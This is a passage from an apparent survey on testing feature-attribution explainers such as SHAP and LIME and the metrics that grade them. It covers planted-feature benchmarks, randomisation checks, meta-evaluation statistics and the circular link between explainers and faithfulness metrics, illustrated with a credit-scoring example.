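Haufe and colleagues defend their property by appealing to how people use explanations. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and the target, or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex. These two cases call for opposite reactions, and we can't tell them apart from the weight alone. I find this a convincing reason to look at the data as well as the model, but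 it doesn't make the weight wrong as an account of what the model uses. The paper mentions a developer who wants to delete unused features, and that developer needs to know that the model uses the suppressor.

The property is also too strict for one of its intended purposes. If a target is 1 when two independent, fair coin flips match, neither flip alone is associated with the target. The property therefore forbids giving importance to either flip, although together they determine the target. Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex interactions between genes as one aim of explanation, and some interactions have this form. The earlier benchmark paper acknowledges that information may lie only in the dependencies between features and leaves that case to later work.

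The property is otherwise easy to satisfy. An explainer that gives every feature 0 has it, and so does one that credits only the collection agency's letter, which the credit formula never uses, as long as past delinquency is associated with default. Someone who wants to learn about the target can use the property to rule out an explainer, but it is not evidence that the explanation describes the model.

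### Planting a feature in real data

Human annotations are an unreliable reference because the model may not use the features people find relevant. Haufe and colleagues add that people may adapt their judgement to the explanations they see. If an explainer keeps highlighting a suppressor, experts may come to believe that it is informative and repeat the mistake in their annotations.

An annotation would be a sound reference if the model had to use the annotated features. Researchers can arrange this by planting a feature. Yang (2019) made an early attempt in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, using a crafted dataset and pairs of models for which the *relative* importance of features was supposed to be known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model could work without using the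 planted object whenever the background predicts the label just as well.

They therefore destroy the alternative first. Their procedure for photographs of two similar bird species is as follows:

1. Reassign the labels by coin toss, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts them.
2. Alter part of every image that now has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or changing its brightness.
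3. Train a classifier and keep it only if its test accuracy is above 95%, which it could hardly reach without using the alteration.
4. Measure what share of the total importance falls in the region that the alteration affects.

The share should be close to 100% for unaltered images too, because the absence of a watermark is as good a clue as its presence. Of 100 classifiers, 70 passed the accuracy test. SHAP did best of the five explainers, placing an average of 69% of its importance in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random placement would have averaged 40%. The explainers generally detected the presence of a watermark more readily than its absence.

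Zhou and colleagues treat all importance outside the altered region as an error, which may be too harsh for some alterations. Comparing part of a photograph with the rest helps to tell whether somebody has brightened that part. The rest would then be a suppressor, and a classifier could legitimately use it. A classifier has less need for this comparison when it is detecting a watermark.

They ran a similar test on beer reviews. After randomising the labels, they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to the words when combining them, reached over 97% accuracy. Many people read attention weights as importances, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that select a few words and classify using only those were much better at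 finding the articles. But when the reviews also contained uninformative articles, these models often selected some of those too.

A planted feature gives a clear right answer only when it is the only useful feature. If the original labels are kept with a probability of 0.8, the rest of the photograph also helps predict the label, and an accurate model can rely on the bird and the watermark in many different proportions. Zhou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide credit for the classifier's accuracy between features. For a perfect classifier, this gives the planted feature at least 70% of the credit. Many of the explanations fell outside the permitted range, but this shows that a method failed at its stated aim only if it claimed to divide credit by Shapley values.

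### Randomising the model

Some tests avoid reference explanations and check a relation that should hold whatever the right explanation is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed the best-known one. It explained an image classifier's prediction, then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and explained the same image again after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so the explanation should change. For some explainers, including guided backpropagation, the explanation hardly changed.

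Failing this test is serious. The explainer that gives a short credit history as the only reason for every applicant would fail it, because it would give the same explanation for a formula with random weights.

Passing the test means much less, because an explainer that outputs random numbers also gives a different answer each time. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps do very well when researchers rank explainers by *how much* their explanations change. They also argued that a good explanation should still somewhat resemble the original. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and a strong signal from the lower layers is likely to affect the output strongly, whatever the weights above. Similarly, in the credit model, both A's method and B's give inquiries an importance of 0 for an applicant without recent inquiries, whatever the weights, so correct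 explanations of the original and randomised formulas must agree on that point.

Hedström and colleagues (2024) kept the basic requirement and proposed two repairs. One averages explanations over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much the explanation's complexity rises once the whole network is random, instead of comparing explanations. This second repair makes sense for a classifier that has learned to concentrate on an object, but it would be a poor test of the credit model. Explanation A's entropy is already close to the maximum there, so random weights would usually lower it.

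### Metamorphic tests

Software engineers use metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output nobody knows. They change the input in a controlled way and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this method to SHAP and LIME.

They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, house prices and wine ratings, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. For 50 test inputs per dataset, they shifted features by a fixed amount and checked five relations. The table gives the percentage of violations.

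| Relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76 | 72 | 66 | too few cases |
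| Shifting a feature with almost no importance changes neither prediction nor explanation | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| The importances of the top two features are in proportion to their effects | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

When SHAP named different top features for two equally good models, the models usually didn't differ in the way the explanations implied (third row). Spieker and colleagues suspect that many such differences between explanations come from the explainer. LIME rarely named different top features, which could mean that one feature dominates or that LIME misses differences between models.

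Most of these relations already assume a definition of importance. In the credit example, A ranks delinquency first and the short history joint last. Resetting delinquency lowers the score by 3 and resetting the short history lowers it by 4, so A violates the first relation. B satisfies it. But A isn't meant to predict the effect of changing one feature at a time, so the violation shows only that A differs from B.

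SHAP has a similar problem with the fourth relation. If a feature's value is close to average, its contribution relative to the average is close to 0, even if the model would react strongly to a shift. This can't fully explain the violations, because LIME broke the relation nearly as often. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation may not be caused by the explainer. They describe their tests as checking whether an explanation is consistent with the model, not whether it is correct.

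Weaker relations avoid the problem. If we add a constant to the credit score, the importances should stay the same. If we double the score, they should double, and if we reorder the columns of the table, they should move with their features. Both A and B satisfy all three relations, so an explainer of either kind that broke one would be faulty. But many bad explainers satisfy them too.

### From constructed cases to ordinary models

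*AttributionLab* (2023), a framework for testing explainers in fully synthetic settings, acknowledges that these settings may look primitive next to real data but presents them as a laboratory for examining explainers before deployment. The value of a good laboratory result depends on whether it carries over to real data, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. In the bird experiments, SHAP's success depended heavily on which alteration the researchers planted. On one version of the beer reviews, the share of attention on the informative articles averaged 15.9% over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. If a result changes this much when the same network is retrained on the same data, it is unlikely to hold for a different network trained on natural data.

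Some successes, such as the gradient's perfect result on logistic regression, shouldn't be expected to carry over to neural networks. That result follows from a linear model having the same slopes everywhere, which a neural network generally doesn't have.

An explainer's failures on benchmarks are more useful than its successes. Haufe and colleagues say that benchmarks can only partly validate an explainer but can refute it by counterexample. However, a counterexample refutes only the claim that the explainer works in general. The explainer may still work on the model someone has.

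Zhou and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap with a dry run. Before explaining the real model, users train one on their own data with a planted feature and check whether the explainer finds it. The data and type of model then match the real case, though the planted feature may be easier to find than whatever is wrong with the real model. SHAP was better at detecting conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, and people need the most help with the faint ones.

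Our lender could do this by randomising the outcomes in its records and adding a field that determines them. An explainer that gave the new field little importance would be a bad choice for finding a single decisive feature. This test would not show how the explainer treats a penalty that applies only when two problems occur together. To test that, the lender would have to plant a joint effect and decide, before grading the explanations, whether each problem should get 2 points or 4.

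## Testing whether a metric is reliable

The lender's dry run tests an explainer, but the lender also needs to test the metric that grades the explainer, which researchers call meta-evaluation. This also lacks an answer key, because checking a metric's grade would require already knowing how good the explanation was. Most meta-evaluations therefore test reliability, which is whether a metric gives consistent results when it should. A reliable metric may still not be valid, meaning it may not measure the property it is named after.

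### Consistency from one input to the next

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows statistics that psychologists use to check that their tests are reliable. It treats each image as an examiner who ranks several explainers by their scores on the metric. If the examiners agree, the metric ranks the explainers in the same order whatever the image.

Krippendorff's α measures this agreement:

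$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings look random. Negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

Suppose a metric ranks three explainers, X, Y and Z, for three loan applicants:

| Explainer | First applicant | Second applicant | Third applicant |
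|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 |

We can measure disagreement between two ranks by their squared difference. The three pairs of X's ranks have squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. The mean is also 2/3 for Y and is 0 for Z, and averaging the three means gives a $D_o$ of 4/9. For $D_e$, we pair up all nine ranks regardless of the explainer, and the mean squared difference is 1.5. This gives an α of 0.70. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, so this metric passes that threshold.

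But if we leave out Z, which always ranks last, $D_o$ is 2/3, $D_e$ is 0.6, and α falls to −0.11. The metric passed only because the comparison included one explainer that was easy to rank.

Tomsett and colleagues ran this test on one image classifier and all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They compared four explainers and an edge detector, which does not use the classifier. The explainers were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces the output back through the network's layers. The metrics tested were AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, AOPC with the least important removed first, and the correlation between each pixel's importance and the change in output when that pixel alone is replaced. The table gives α, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC.

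| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Every value is well below 0.65. The highest one benefits from the edge detector, much as our example benefited from Z.

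The rankings averaged over all images also changed with the way pixels were removed. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked highest if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP ranked highest if random colours did. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the order, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. Tomsett and colleagues say this is partly because explanations that look like outlines rank flat patches of colour as least important, and painting over a flat patch removes little information.

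A low α doesn't prove that the metric is at fault, because one explainer may really be better on frogs and another on trucks. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model, the explainer and the metric. But when α is low, we can't use the average ranking to decide which explainer to trust on the next image. This matters for our applicant, who wants the best explanation of her own refusal. A researcher who wants to know which explainer is better on average can still get a precise answer from 10,000 images, however much the individual rankings vary.

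Their second statistic, inter-method reliability, checks whether a metric's values for different explainers rise and fall together from image to image. The average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.67 for AOPC with the most important pixels first, and between 0.13 and 0.18 for the single-pixel metric. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses both this test and α and treats a high correlation as desirable.

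A high correlation may not be a good sign. In the credit model, an applicant whose only problem is recent inquiries has an AOPC of 2 under both A's method and B's, while our applicant has 5.5 under A's and 4.9 under B's. Both values are lower for the first applicant because her score can't fall as far. A metric that measured only how far each applicant's score could fall would have a perfect correlation here, but it would contain no information about the explanations.

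α also depends on the model. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the classifier is trained in order to get more consistent rankings. That could help a developer who is still choosing a model, but an auditor has to test the metric on the model already in use. Tomsett and colleagues likewise present their figures as an illustration of what can go wrong, and recommend that users repeat the tests on their own data and model.

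### Ignoring trivial changes and noticing serious ones

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test whether a metric's values stay nearly the same after a trivial change to the input or the model, and whether they move after a serious one. A change counts as trivial if the model still predicts the same class, and as serious if the class changes. In their framework, MetaQuantus, the evaluator adds noise to either the input or the network's weights, computes new explanations, and applies the metric again.

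MetaQuantus then calculates four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- After trivial changes, a statistical test compares the old and new metric values. Its p-value is the first number, so a high number is supposed to mean that the values stayed the same.
- After serious changes, the same test gives the second number, which is 1 minus the p-value.
- The third is the share of explainers that keep their rank after trivial changes. If three explainers had ranks 2, 1 and 3 and now have 2, 3 and 1, the share is one third.
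- The fourth is the share of cases in which the metric value gets worse after serious changes.

Their mean is the meta-consistency score. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs with noise in the network's weights. It also includes a deliberately useless metric that Hedström and colleagues built as a check, which always returns the same values regardless of the model or the explanations.

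| Metric | Values stay (trivial) | Values move (serious) | Ranks stay (trivial) | Values worsen (serious) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | 0.22 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Constant metric | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

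Pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance as AOPC does, was clearly better than the faithfulness correlation. The strongest evidence against the correlation is the 0.33 in the third column. That experiment compared three explainers, and shuffling three ranks at random leaves one third of them unchanged on average, so noise too weak to change the classifier's decision was enough to reduce the correlation's ranking of explainers to chance level. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, six explainers were compared and the share of ranks left unchanged was 0.19, barely above the one sixth expected by chance.

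The mean is less useful than the four numbers behind it. The constant metric has a slightly higher mean than the faithfulness correlation, although the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Hedström and colleagues count their check as a success because the constant metric gets 0 on both tests with serious changes, but a user who sees only the mean would miss those zeros. The pointing game, a real metric that checks whether the pixel with the highest importance falls inside the object's outline, did no better on MNIST with noise in the weights, where its four numbers were exactly 1, 0, 1 and 0. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the outlined areas are so large that almost any explanation can hit them.

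The first number also has a statistical problem. When trivial noise changes the metric values at random, with no tendency up or down, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5, not 1. Of the 20 values reported for ImageNet, 14 lie between 0.45 and 0.57, so this number hardly distinguishes most of the metrics. It can also be very low when the noise is harmless, because with 1,024 images the test can detect a shift far too small to affect any comparison. On MNIST with noise in the images, for example, entropy scored 0.01 although the ranking of the explainers did not change.

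The tests with serious changes depend on the stronger assumption that explanations get worse when the input or the model is badly disturbed. This assumption can fail, because an explainer can describe a scrambled model as accurately as the original. Suppose someone changes the lender's formula to $HU + 2D + Q$. Our applicant's score falls to 4, and the lender, which refuses scores above 5, now accepts her. B's method reports 1, 1, 2 and 1, the exact drops from resetting one feature at a time, so its infidelity for single removals is 0 both before and after the change. The unchanged infidelity is correct, but MetaQuantus would count it as a failure to react. AOPC for A's method would fall from 5.5 to 2.6 and pass, but only because the applicant's score starts lower.

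The 0.02 for maximum sensitivity is similarly hard to interpret. It means that explanations of the disturbed network were hardly ever less stable than those of the original, which could be true. MetaQuantus can expose a metric whose rankings change under imperceptible noise, or one that gives the same value regardless of what changes, but a low fourth number needs an explanation before it counts against a metric.

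### Telling explanations from random numbers

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) avoids that assumption by keeping the model and input fixed and varying the explanation. Conflicts between metrics on real text prompted the study. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked best of four on one metric and worst on another, sufficiency.

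They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better value to the more faithful of two explanations. If $u \succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ rates it so, then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Calculating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues pair an explainer's output with a list of random numbers, one per word. The random numbers don't depend on the model, so the explainer's output is very likely more faithful. Chan and colleagues prove that if the chance of this assumption failing is below ε for every pair, the resulting estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity, apart from sampling error. They argue that ε is small but don't measure it.

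The study tested six metrics on three text datasets and two kinds of neural network, with explanations from LIME, single-word removal, gradients and Integrated Gradients. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were more diagnostic than the others and needed fewer runs of the model. Two correlation-based metrics also did fairly well but took much longer to compute. Of the two worst metrics, one checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class, and the other finds the smallest share of top-ranked words that must be removed to change it. The first has only two possible values, so it can easily give both explanations in a pair the same score.

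If the explainers are sound, a metric that can't distinguish their output from random numbers is of little use for comparing them. But they may not be sound. In ROAR, for example, gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random choices. If an explainer does no better than chance, a good metric should have a diagnosticity near one half on its explanations, and the test would wrongly reject the metric.

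The choice of explainers can also decide which metric wins. In the credit example, a random explanation is equally likely to put any of the four features first. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency with one feature then give the explainer's output a strictly better value than the random list in the following share of cases:

| Source of the faithful explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
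| A | 25% | 75% |
| B | 50% | 0% |
| A or B with equal probability | 37.5% | 37.5% |

With A as the faithful explanation, sufficiency looks like the better metric, and with B it looks useless. Yet A and B are both accurate descriptions of the model in different senses. (Many of the remaining cases are ties, because there are only four features.)

Random lists are also easy to recognise, so a metric that can do this may still be unable to rank two real explanations. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adds that the two best-scoring metrics can create off-manifold inputs because they delete words. A metric with high diagnosticity can still have this problem, because it could separate real explanations from random ones using the model's behaviour on such inputs.

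*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary language by editing models. In principle, an edit gives researchers some control over what the model relies on, so the unfaithful explanation in a pair needn't be random and can instead be a plausible sentence that cites the wrong fact.

### How much metrics of the same property disagree

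Psychologists also check whether different tests of one trait agree. When Tomsett and colleagues did this for their metrics, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and AOPC (most important pixels first) ranged from 0.00 for SHAP's explanations to 0.34 for the gradient's. They conclude that the metrics generally did not measure the same quantity. Even two versions of AOPC that alter the same pixels, one with average colours and the other with random colours, had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

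In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) compared metrics across these three properties, using "correctness" to mean faithfulness. They used seven explainers to explain an image classifier's predictions on 50 photographs, averaged each metric's values for each explainer, and measured the correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means that two metrics ranked the explainers identically.

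| First metric | Second metric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (correctness) | Average increase (correctness) | 0.96 |
| Deletion (correctness) | Local prediction error (correctness) | 0.43 |
| Change in explanation (stability) | Surrogate stability (stability) | 0.82 |
| Surrogate stability (stability) | Local prediction error (correctness) | 1.00 |
| Match with gaze (plausibility) | Similarity to gaze (plausibility) | 0.61 |
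| Average increase (correctness) | Match with gaze (plausibility) | −0.86 |

A stability metric and a correctness metric agree perfectly, while two correctness metrics reach only 0.43. The likely reason is that both metrics in the perfect pair turn the explanation into a linear formula and use it to predict the classifier's output on nearly identical images, whereas Deletion blackens up to half of the picture. The average drop and the average increase, which also agree closely, both hide the pixels that the explanation rates as unimportant. How similarly two metrics are computed seems to predict their agreement better than whether they are named after the same property.

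Seven explainers are too few for exact conclusions. A correlation of 0.43 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34), but the true relationship could also be much stronger. The result for average increase, a correctness metric, and gaze is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The explainers that best matched where people looked tended to do worst on average increase, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against treating plausibility as faithfulness.

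An explainer can also use a calculation similar to a metric's. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output, much like B's method. The paper used two faithfulness metrics. The faithfulness estimate correlates the importances with the changes in output after features are perturbed. Selectivity removes features in order of importance, and lower values are better.

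For models of moderate accuracy, on cases that all the models had classified correctly, the faithfulness estimate averaged 0.91 for feature ablation, 0.45 for KernelSHAP and 0.20 for LIME. Selectivity on the same cases was 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation scored so well on the faithfulness estimate because the method and the metric follow similar perturbation logic. The credit example supports their suspicion, because the faithfulness correlation for single removals is 1 for B and −0.75 for A. The near-tie on selectivity could mean that the explainers are about equally good at ordering features, or that the metric is not sensitive enough to separate them.

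Hedström and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement between metrics. They find that metrics of the same property resemble each other more than metrics of different properties. But they compare the metrics' four MetaQuantus numbers, not the scores the metrics give the same explanations, and two metrics can be equally sensitive to noise and still rank the explainers in opposite orders.

### Consistent and still wrong

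In the credit model, reliability can't determine whether A's or B's method is better, because two versions of the same metric are perfectly reliable but disagree. The methods order the features differently for only three kinds of applicant, those who have a short history and high credit use together with a delinquency, recent inquiries or both. For all three, comprehensiveness rates B's method higher when computed with one feature and A's method higher when computed with two. Krippendorff's α is 1, the highest possible value, for both versions.

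More data wouldn't resolve this conflict, because neither version contains error that averaging could remove. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a study of how reliably a metric measures some requirement doesn't establish that the metric specifies the right requirement. Agreement between metrics doesn't establish this either. If the lender tested only comprehensiveness, AOPC and the deletion curve, all with two or more features removed, it might take their agreement on A as independent confirmation, even though all three give better results to explanations that lower the score quickly.

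Tomsett and colleagues say that a valid metric must be reliable, which is true when the quantity being measured stays the same. But a valid metric may rank explainers differently on different images if their quality varies from image to image, and two valid metrics may disagree if they measure different things. A low α or a low correlation is therefore evidence against a metric only when there is reason to expect a stable ranking.

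Testing a metric's validity directly would need explanations of known quality. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues tried to create some using images generated by rules. They could do this only for very simple models, and they couldn't tell from the results how the metrics behave with more complex models and data.

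## Checking whether an explanation can score well without being good

Researchers have few explanations of known quality to test a metric against, but they can find the explanation that scores best on the metric and check whether it is any good. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) use this idea to challenge the whole field. They ask why, if an explanation's quality is just its value on a metric, researchers invent explainers such as LIME and then grade them instead of searching directly for the explanation with the best value.

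An explanation is said to solve a metric if no other explanation of the same prediction gets a better value. Some explainers already produce such explanations. For example, occlusion (the method behind explanation B) removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output, so it solves any metric that compares importances with those same drops.

### Searching for the best value

Zhou and Shah chose a target that combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over every number of top features. If $S_l$ is the set of the top $l$ features out of $L$, the difference between the two averages is

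$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[s(x^{S_l}) - s(x^{\setminus S_l})\big],$$

and higher is better. Only the order of the features matters. The sentences in their experiment averaged 19 words, which can be ordered in more than $10^{17}$ ways, so they used a beam search:

1. Try each word in first place and calculate the part of the sum that this already determines.
2. Keep the best 100 of these partial rankings and drop the rest.
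3. Extend each one with every remaining word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until every word has a rank, then take the best complete ranking.
5. Turn the ranks into numbers and shift them all by the same amount, so that as many words as possible have the sign of their individual effect on the output.

The search is possible because each term in the sum depends only on which features are in the top $l$.

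In the credit example, this search ranks the delinquency first, the inquiries second, and the short history and high credit use last. This is explanation A's ranking, which has a Δ of 0.7, compared with −0.5 for B. A search for the highest averaged comprehensiveness (the AOPC formula) instead ranks the short history first, then the delinquency, the inquiries and high credit use. This ranking has a value of 6.0, compared with 5.5 for A and 4.9 for B. High credit use comes last because resetting the short history already removes the joint penalty. This is the best order for lowering the score step by step, but it is misleading as a list of importances because the short history and high credit use play identical roles in the formula.

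Zhou and Shah ran their search on a neural network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table compares the search with standard explainers on the target metric, two metrics the search did not use, and a test with planted sentences.

| Explainer | Target Δ (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the class changes (lower is better) | Correlation with single-word drops (higher is better) | Planted words found, one class | Planted words found, both classes |
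|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The search was also fast. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step still gave a Δ of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds, while LIME took 4.75 seconds.

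Optimising explanations for a metric may make that metric a worse measure of their quality, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The second and third columns give limited evidence of this, since the search did best on the metric most similar to its target and was third on the other. The search might also exploit quirks of the model, ranking a word highly because removing it happened to matter in one odd fragment. To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks. The values for the search fell slightly faster than the others on two metrics, but it kept the best results even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks.

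For the last two columns, they randomised the labels and added a sentence that revealed the new label, either to the positive examples only or to both classes. The search did best when only the positive examples had the added sentence. They explain that removing it from a positive example produces an ordinary negative one, so the target measures exactly the right change. When both classes have added sentences, removing one produces a text that belongs to neither class, and the search scored worse than LIME, occlusion and the gradient. So an explanation optimised for one metric did well on tests that make the same comparisons as that metric, and less well on others. The experiment covers one model and short sentences, and the search yields only a ranking, not meaningful numbers.

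One standard metric can be rejected without a theory of faithfulness, because random explanations scored best on it, with 0.599 against 0.342 for LIME. The metric adds words back from least to most important and checks that the output rises steadily. Explainers rank words that count against the prediction lowest, so if the ranking is right, the output should fall before it rises, which lowers the score. A random order gives a steadier rise.

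### Definitions that double as metrics

From these results Zhou and Shah draw a general claim, which they call the definition-evaluation duality. Every metric defines an explainer, namely the search for its best value. Conversely, every explainer defines a metric. If $d(x)$ is the explainer's output, an evaluator can grade any other explanation $e$ by

$$m(x,e) = -\lVert e - d(x)\rVert,$$

and the explainer itself gets the highest possible value. On this view, it is a matter of habit that researchers treat the gradient as a definition of importance and comprehensiveness as a test of it.

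The mathematics of the duality is hard to dispute, but it doesn't make all metrics equally good. A metric built from SHAP's output gives no reason to prefer SHAP, and Zhou and Shah themselves call that use of the duality seemingly circular. Comprehensiveness has at least some support that doesn't come from an explainer, because people want to know what would happen without a feature. Still, the duality means that a measure isn't necessarily independent of explainers just because it is called a metric.

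### The circularity of explainers and metrics

Rawal and colleagues show that the same circle runs through a large family of metrics in actual use. These metrics read an explanation $g$ as the slopes of a straight-line formula that should predict the model's output near the input $x$. They pick a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_x$ of altered inputs $z$ and add up the prediction errors, measured by some function $F$:

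$$\ell(g) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}_x} F\big(s(z),\; s(x) + g\cdot(z-x)\big).$$

For a fixed $F$ and neighbourhood, some $g$ minimizes this sum. Calculating that $g$ is itself a way of explaining the model, and by definition no other explainer can score better than it on this metric.

If $F$ is the squared error, we can write the winner down. Let $d = z - x$, and take the average over the neighbourhood. Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives the ordinary least-squares formula

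$$g^{*} = \big(\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\,(s(z)-s(x))\big],$$

provided the altered inputs vary enough for the inverse to exist. Infidelity is a metric of this kind, which is why its best explanation depends on the perturbations, as Yeh and colleagues proved.

Rawal and colleagues find that LIME's explanation scores best with squared error and Gaussian noise around the input. Much as with infidelity, the gradient scores best as the noise approaches zero, and SHAP scores best when the altered inputs replace weighted sets of features with their average values.

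Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, had worked out the correspondence in more detail. They prove that eight common explainers all fit a linear model to the original one and differ only in the neighbourhood and in what has to match, the outputs or their slopes. Seven of them are:

| Altered inputs | What has to match | Explainer that fits best |
|---|---|---|
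| One feature at a time switched off | output | Occlusion |
| Sets of features switched off, with Shapley weights | output | KernelSHAP |
| Sets of features switched off, with more weight on small changes | output | LIME |
| Gaussian noise | output | C-LIME, a variant of LIME |
| Gaussian noise | slopes | SmoothGrad |
| Vanishingly small Gaussian noise | slopes | Gradient |
| Points between the baseline and the input | slopes | Integrated Gradients |

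By this account, the method Rawal and colleagues call LIME is, strictly speaking, LIME's variant for continuous features, but their argument doesn't depend on the name.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear model. If the model is itself linear, that distance is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error. The credit model's distance is greater than zero, because no linear formula can reproduce a penalty that applies only when two problems occur together.

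They then checked whether the choice of test determines which explainer scores best in practice. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 of its predictions, and altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest. A smaller change in the output meant a better score. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The explainers in the first group remove features or shrink them towards zero, while those in the second make small changes to them.

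Their own solution is to require that an explainer recover a linear model exactly. For continuous features, the gradient passes this check and SHAP fails, but only because SHAP reports contributions rather than coefficients, as in OpenXAI's comparison with coefficients. This check therefore also depends on a particular definition of importance.

Rawal and colleagues extend their argument to PGI, but they overstate its similarity to LIME when they call the two interchangeable apart from PGI's use of absolute instead of squared errors. PGI measures only how much the output moves when the top features change; it doesn't use the explanation's numbers to predict anything. Suppose the output is $X_1^2 + 0.1X_2$ and both features are 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the best linear fit has slopes of 0 and 0.1, so it ranks $X_2$ first. But noise in $X_1$ moves the output by 1 on average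 and noise in $X_2$ by only 0.08, so the explanation with the better PGI ranks $X_1$ first. The two agree when the noise is very small, since both then follow the gradient. PGI also shares LIME's reliance on artificial inputs, which is why models built to fool LIME and SHAP sometimes mislead PGI as well.

Scoring these explainers with these metrics therefore partly tests whether they share the metrics' assumptions. For KernelSHAP, a metric with matching weights would also show how far sampling left the result from the optimum of its own objective. That is useful for checking the software, but it is not a reason to choose Shapley values over slopes.

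### Better values for the same explanations

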